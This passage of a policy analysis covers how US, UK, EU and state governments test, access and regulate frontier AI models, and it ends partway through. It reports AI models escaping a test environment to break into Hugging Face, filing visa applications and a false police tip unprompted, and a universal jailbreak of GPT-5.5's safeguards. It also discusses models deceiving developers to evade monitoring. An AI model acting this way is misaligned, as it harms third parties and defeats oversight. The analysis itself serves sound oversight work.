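A government that learns late about a new capability has less time to prepare. In spring 2026, the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to reconsider its opposition to AI safety measures. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, met technology companies and trade groups at the end of April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By then Anthropic had chosen the model's first outside users.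 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted that they reportedly included the National Security Agency (NSA) but not the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Safety claims are hard to judge because a developer can change its safeguards after a test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and relied on filters and user vetting to prevent misuse of the model's most dangerous hacking skills. Britain's AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past those safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that in its own tests the final version blocked every serious jailbreak it had verified, but AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer points out that the fix may well have worked, and that OpenAI also monitors requests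 and bans suspicious accounts, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fix.

Officials tend to write rules about the models they know. The June 2026 export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors or equivalents, according to a reportedly leaked copy of the order. Some reports suggest that Anthropic finished training a successor later that month, and the controls did not cover it. A rule also needs a test that measures the right thing. Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will pass an agent that made a huge mistake on the way, so the tester has to see every step. In ordinary use, the developer or the business running the agent usually holds the records of those steps.

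Incident investigations can start months late if only the developer knows that its model was responsible. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Anthropic had discovered the incidents only in late September. The department had held the applications all along but apparently did not know that an AI model had written them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. If a company looks for incidents late, or in only some of its logs, the government's investigation is likely to be late or incomplete too.

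### The American testing centre

The main American testing body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024 covering joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

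In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured innovation without guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies.

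CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, so staff can presumably use secret material they could not send to a company's servers. The centre also tests models after release, as Hadas Gold of CNN reported, so it has a chance to notice later changes. The number of evaluations does not show how thorough they were, or whether any developer delayed or altered a release because of one.

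CAISI had no permanent legal basis when it announced the agreements. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days in April 2026. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

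By November the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it still had no permanent head. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That would pay for about 2% of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The centre released a detailed assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, but it has since stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

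Two former officials told Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior officials would move there. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders will find it harder to judge between these views, because suppressed findings would be harder to spot.

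### Executive Order 14409: up to 30 days' access

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the security agencies a larger role in testing. He had abandoned an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The final order asks for access 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

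1. The NSA, CISA, the Treasury and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building exceeds the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
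4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to do any of this. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could give the government two days and still comply with the wording. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that because the threshold is classified, developers may have to ask the government whether their own models exceed it.

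The tests cover hacking, so a model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology could fall below the threshold. The access provisions apply to models that a developer plans to release, but it is unclear how far they extend to models that staff use internally.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework, the detailed rules for running the scheme. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished on time but would not reveal the contents. Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they planned to show it only to participants, so American allies would not see the details either. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta,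 Google and Nvidia among the companies with access.

The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose whether a company had taken part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check whether the review found anything wrong.

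Pressure to publish the framework has so far had little visible effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release it. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still called for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The administration has also not explained how it will check whether companies keep to a further voluntary safety pact made in September.

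The government has been stricter about incidents. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately. It called this "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found that its statement included no penalties. A company could still miss an incident and so fail to report it, as Anthropic did for months.

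### Britain's access and the American request

The UK government set up its institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. If its budget is eight times CAISI's, it has about $80 million a year. It publishes some findings that are awkward for developers. It reported that GPT-5.5 was the best model yet at individual hacking tasks, and that institute staff had broken through the model's safeguards. In April 2026 it had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was otherwise limiting to American organisations.

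Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible.

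The request only delays British testing, but a delay can prevent a test before release. If the American review takes 30 days and the company releases the model the next day, the British institute gets no time to test it first. The public also loses information, because the British institute still publishes, while the American centre has stopped. A second group of testers may also catch something the first missed.

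Britain therefore depends on the consent of both a foreign company and that company's government, even though it has more money for testing than the American centre.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | What the public learns | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the American centre | Models before and after release, some with reduced safeguards | Little, since the centre stopped publishing | The agreements are voluntary |
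| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with models above a secret hacking threshold | What participants choose to mention | It needs no licence to release the model |
| Agreements with the British institute | Models before release, unless the developer withholds them | Selected findings, including failures | The institute has to wait or go without |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Reports of incidents the company has noticed | The force expects companies to tell the public | The force has named no penalty |

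### The June export controls

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order. Officials had only part of the information they wanted when they acted.

Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could jailbreak the models and use the hacking capabilities that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to block. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. The America First Policy Institute refers to a demonstration of the jailbreak but does not say who gave it.

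A demonstration proves that at least one method works, but it doesn't show how many people could repeat that method, how much the jailbroken model would help a skilled attacker, or whether a foreign service had already used the method. The classified tests could have settled these questions only if the agencies had built them in ten days. CAISI had an agreement to test Anthropic's models, but none of the reported reasons for the controls includes a CAISI result.

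Officials can be right to act on evidence this weak. Suppose that cutting off access to the models would prevent a serious attack. The cut-off is worthwhile if the chance that leaving the models available leads to an attack, multiplied by the harm from that attack, is greater than the harm from the cut-off. If an attack would do 200 times as much harm as a three-week cut-off, for example, a chance of more than 1 in 200 is enough. Commerce could also reverse a cut-off later, which it could not do with an attack.

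Nobody outside government knows whether officials did such a calculation, and officials would have had trouble estimating the inputs. The demonstration was a reason to raise their estimate of p. To estimate H, they needed to know what the models added to the tools attackers already had, which takes extensive testing. Anthropic had the most experience with the models, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping them on sale.

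The controls probably did more harm than their wording implied. Anthropic cut off every user, including the trusted partners who had been using its technology to find and repair weaknesses in software. The controls also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, so the controls may have kept the models from some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

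Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected trusted partners and their foreign employees use both models, citing "progress" on safeguards and on addressing the risk that the models would reach prohibited users. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after further progress, and on Mythos 5 later.

Outsiders cannot check a standard like "progress." Anthropic might have blocked only the jailbreak in the demonstration, blocked every similar method, or persuaded officials that the danger was smaller than they had thought, and each would justify a very different level of confidence in Fable. AISI had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. The company had repaired its safeguards, but it remained unclear whether anyone independent had tested the repair. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported in July that technology companies and policy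 groups were worried about the government's lack of openness, and saw little sign of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

### Who learns from a secret test?

Hadfield wants information to reach both regulators and the academics whose research informs them. Secret testing helps only the regulators, who can become less dependent on companies. Everyone else still depends on what companies and the government disclose. An official with a security clearance may learn that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but a university researcher cannot see the test, repeat it or compare its results with other work. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the June order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

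There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking could help attackers until the weaknesses it describes are fixed. Published test questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores. Developers may also share more information if the government protects their trade secrets. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the main practical benefit of early access is a head start in attacking and defending computer networks, which any government would want to keep private.

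Semafor also argues that the government has little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. This is a weaker argument for secrecy, because agencies need outside criticism more when their methods are immature. OpenAI could find the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified because the test was public. A classified test could have similar faults, and far fewer people would be able to find them.

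Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to test questions and detailed results, and are much less convincing for the definition of a covered model or general evaluation criteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details must stay classified but argues for publishing the rest. Otherwise people may suspect the government of approving models out of favouritism or blocking them, as it did Mythos and Fable, out of political hostility. A developer might use a published threshold to keep its score just below it, but under a voluntary scheme it can already avoid review by not taking part.

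Another weakness is that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor could catch errors without exposing secrets, but the check would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. The public would still have to trust people whose work it could not read.

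Secrecy also affects which dangers the government studies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security issue overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A classified hacking test would not reveal whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or gives worse advice to people with certain names. Researchers can study those questions without secret material, and the government has much less reason to hide its findings.

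Drug regulation offers a possible compromise. The FDA keeps manufacturing secrets confidential but publishes much of its reviewers' reasoning when it approves a new drug. A similar summary for an AI model could state which version the government tested, what access the testers had, which skills they measured and whether they retested the model after any fixes. AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 came close. They disclosed that the safeguards had failed after six hours of expert work and that the institute had not verified the final version, but not how to repeat the jailbreak.

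## What can the law compel developers to reveal?

The American and British testing schemes depend on companies' consent, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself and fine a company that refuses. California requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from January 2027, but neither state can send anyone in to check. Congress has yet to vote on a bill that would give licensed assessors access to developers' records, staff and systems.

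### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that developers offer in the EU. It sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example because of its capabilities or number of users. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training compute was below the threshold, so the stricter rules would not cover it unless the Commission designates it.

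A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to the registry Hadfield and her co-authors proposed in 2023.

Developers must keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including its design, training methods, data and computation, and hand it over on request. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models already on the market by then. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and several other American developers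 have signed, sets out how to comply.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a request. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information late that month. The Act protects trade secrets in developers' answers, so outsiders may learn little from them.

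Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Evaluators may use "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which is the code for the programs that train and run a model. The article does not mention weights, checkpoints or training data. The Commission could argue that a copy of the weights is an "appropriate technical means", and a developer could reply that an API is enough. Experts with only an API would, like Hadfield's auditor, have trouble working out which training steps or filters produced an answer, unless they obtained that information under Article 91.

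Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access, ignoring a request and giving misleading answers can all lead to a fine. Britain's AISI had no such power when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But the Commission's power over a model depends on the model having a link to the European market, and a developer may be able to avoid that link by not offering the model there.

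### California: reports without inspectors

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires these developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

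Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they propose, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual account of incidents with the companies' names removed.

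SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The law gives the office no right to inspect a developer or test its models, so officials may have no way to recognise a false statement.

The government could also learn about problems from a developer's employees. SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on how the company is handling each concern. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may not be protected.

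In September 2026, California passed two laws on outside assessment. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state certifies independent verification organisations. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

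Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom soon brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. For now, the two laws regulate the auditors but let developers decide what access to give them.

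### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that the 72 hours begin once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one has definitely occurred.

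The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write detailed rules. Large developers must register with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, so the office will at least know which companies it oversees. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds no whistleblower protections in it.

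Illinois' SB 315 adds what both states lack, a compulsory outside check. From 2028, it requires annual independent audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill borrows much of SB 53, including quarterly summaries on internal use, and adds two kinds of outside check.

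A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A company could pass this audit by writing a weak framework and following it. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would therefore also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough.

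These assessors would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessors would have to disclose any important limits on what they saw. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order extra assessments to reproduce or validate their findings. Each violation of these rules could cost up to $1 million for every day it continued. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development or internal use.

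The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would require companies to report more kinds of incidents and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before early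 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) predicts interest from both parties but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because the president's party no longer controls Congress.

| Law | Who must tell whom | What | When | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers to the Commission | Models above the threshold, technical documents, serious incidents | Notice within two weeks; documents on request; incidents without undue delay | The Commission or experts it appoints |
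| California SB 53 | Developers to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks, model reports, incidents, summaries on internal use | At release; incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months | Nobody has a right to inspect |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors to the Government Operations Agency | Their qualifications and methods | Registration from 2029 | The agency oversees auditors, not models |
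| New York RAISE Act | Developers to the public and the new state office | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration | From 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Nobody has a right to inspect |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers to an outside auditor | What the auditor needs for the audit | Every year from 2028 | The auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers to the public and the Commerce Department | Frameworks, model reports, incidents, summaries on internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every three months | Auditors; licensed assessors for the largest companies |

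### Would a regulator have heard about Hugging Face?

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a practical test of these laws. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that it did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The statute mostly supports them. It lists four kinds of incident:

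1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury. There are no reports that the break-in hurt anyone.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only those that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported losses on that scale.
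3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again with no reported injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This requires no injury, but excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

It is unclear whether the fourth kind covers this episode. Goyal and colleagues summarise the exclusion as if it applied to evaluations in general, but it is tied to a specific behaviour, deceiving the developer, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so it may not apply. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the episode only if the agents had used deception and the company had concluded that the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that finds a hole in its test environment can escape without deceiving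 anyone. A cautious company might have reported the break-in, but one that did not would have had a reasonable defence.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The state may review these reports but does not have to. OpenAI's next quarterly summary might have mentioned the break-in, but perhaps months later and without the underlying records.

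New York's law was not yet in force, and would probably have left the same doubt. The wiki entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident, with the same conditions about death and injury. The lower standard of proof helps when a company is unsure what happened, but it doesn't settle whether a known event counts as an incident under the law. Illinois' audits will not begin until 2028.

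The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that this applies throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it. But it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers an unreleased model that a company tests only in the United States. The Commission also could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

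The FRONTIER Act would have given the clearest answer. Its list of incidents includes "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is killed or injured. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but agents that leave their test environment and attack another company fit its ordinary meaning. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it once it knew enough to reasonably believe this had happened.

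OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposed a narrower duty to report incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that would exclude models the public has never been able to use, including those involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI separately proposed that outside assessors examine highly capable models in internal use.

Even with a broad definition of an incident and a short deadline, reporting depends on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic discovered only in late September that its model had submitted a visa application in May. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period would have started in September.

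### Three gaps for internal models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines the EU rules, the California and New York laws and an earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The paper finds three weaknesses in how they cover internal models.

One problem is that it's unclear when these laws cover models used inside a company. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model might start as an experiment for ten researchers and gradually take over much of the company's programming without anyone deciding to deploy it. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and an explanatory passage treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if it were on the market. A developer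 that uses an internal model in its Paris office is therefore probably covered, but the case is much weaker if staff use the model only in San Francisco.

Another weakness is that the rules assume a finished product. A company can assess an internal model in January, then spend February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The American state laws require summaries every three months, but the developer decides which changes require new disclosures in between. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the developer is again the first to judge whether they have.

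The third weakness is that officials must rely on what developers tell them. A developer's summary can leave out the test results that would show whether its conclusion is right. The power to demand evidence helps only if officials know whom to ask. The 2025 federal bill would have let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials might never have learned that a company had an internal model that the bill covered. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying companies, though not their models. In the EU, detailed reports on individual models are due only when a developer puts a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly sees a general description of the company's safety procedures.

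The FRONTIER Act would do more about the second and third weaknesses than about the first. Its assessors would cover internal use and could compare a company's claims with its records. They would have seven days to report if a model's new capabilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Developers would have to register their names, offices, owners and contacts, but not a list of their models. Smaller developers would have an annual audit of their frameworks but no continuing assessment.

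### Cost, small firms and conflicting rules

Opponents argue that state AI laws cost too much. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the Computer & Communications Industry Association's estimate that overriding the laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few deal with frontier models. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what safety reports from a handful of companies would cost.

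METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. That is less than 0.1% of the estimated computing cost of Grok 4. The $400,000 excludes investigators' pay and the developer's staff time, and continuous assessment would cost more.

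The current thresholds are unlikely to burden small firms, since a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $98 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model is not a "frontier developer" under SB 53 unless it uses, or plans to use, that much computation itself. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected that SB 1047 imposed strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people used it in high-risk settings. SB 53 still uses size to decide which models it covers, but mainly requires disclosure. The high threshold also excludes capable models such as Kimi K2.5, which used about one-seventeenth of the required computation.

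Conflicting state rules are a more serious concern. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard.

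So far, the differences between California's and New York's laws are manageable. Both require the same kind of framework, and a company that reports every suspected incident within 72 hours will meet both deadlines. The larger risk is that regulators will interpret the same words differently. For example, New York's office and California might define "extensive" internal use differently. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

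OpenAI wants Congress to build on the state laws and then override them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would allow state laws that are more protective. Companies could still face several sets of rules, but a state could respond to an incident like the one at Hugging Face without waiting for Congress.

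## How much access does an audit need, and what does granting it risk?

The EU's AI Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act both provide for outsiders to examine a model, but EU law leaves open how much of the model they may see. How much they need depends on what they want to find out. An auditor testing for bias gains most from extra queries, while one checking whether a developer is passing off false answers needs to see the model's internal computations. Deeper access can expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model. Developers can reduce these risks by limiting what auditors can copy and by borrowing safeguards from other industries. Keeping an auditor's test questions secret from the developer is harder, and most technical methods for doing so are still experimental.

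### From answers to internal documents

A language model splits a request into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, which the model converts into a probability. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary user sees only the tokens it picks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by how much more the auditor can see.

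| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to requests | Tests of skills and behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or a few activations | More precise scores, better searches for failures |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Automated searches for failures, study of their causes |
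| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Tracing a problem to its source, choosing better tests |

Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three because an auditor can have a developer's documents without the model, or the reverse.

Access to token probabilities lets auditors run some tests with far fewer queries. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An auditor who sees only answers has to ask the question repeatedly and count the correct ones. After 100 tries, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point takes 2,100 tries. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read the 70% from a single reply. The reduction is smaller for models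 that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the preceding reasoning.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent classification. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

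| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | API, checkpoints, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, token probabilities, filter responses | All activations and gradients, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Tool settings, methods used in internal tests | Contents of the datasets, full internal test reports |
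| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The levels are meant to define a vague term in the EU's Code of Practice, which promises evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least Level 1, but acknowledge that others may interpret it differently. They think developers could offer Level 2 immediately. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

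An audit report has to list what the auditor could do, because the same access label can describe very different arrangements. A member of the public with an API account and a Level 1 evaluator both have black-box access, but the evaluator can also switch off the filters and test a version of the model that never learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. OpenAI sold a form of fine-tuning to the public, and Betley's group used it to discover emergent misalignment without seeing GPT-4o's weights.

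Evaluators need time as much as they need access. In a week, they can run tests they already have, but they have little chance to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents don't help much if they have no time to read them. But if testing before release takes longer, the developer may change the model during that time and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

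### The argument for looking inside

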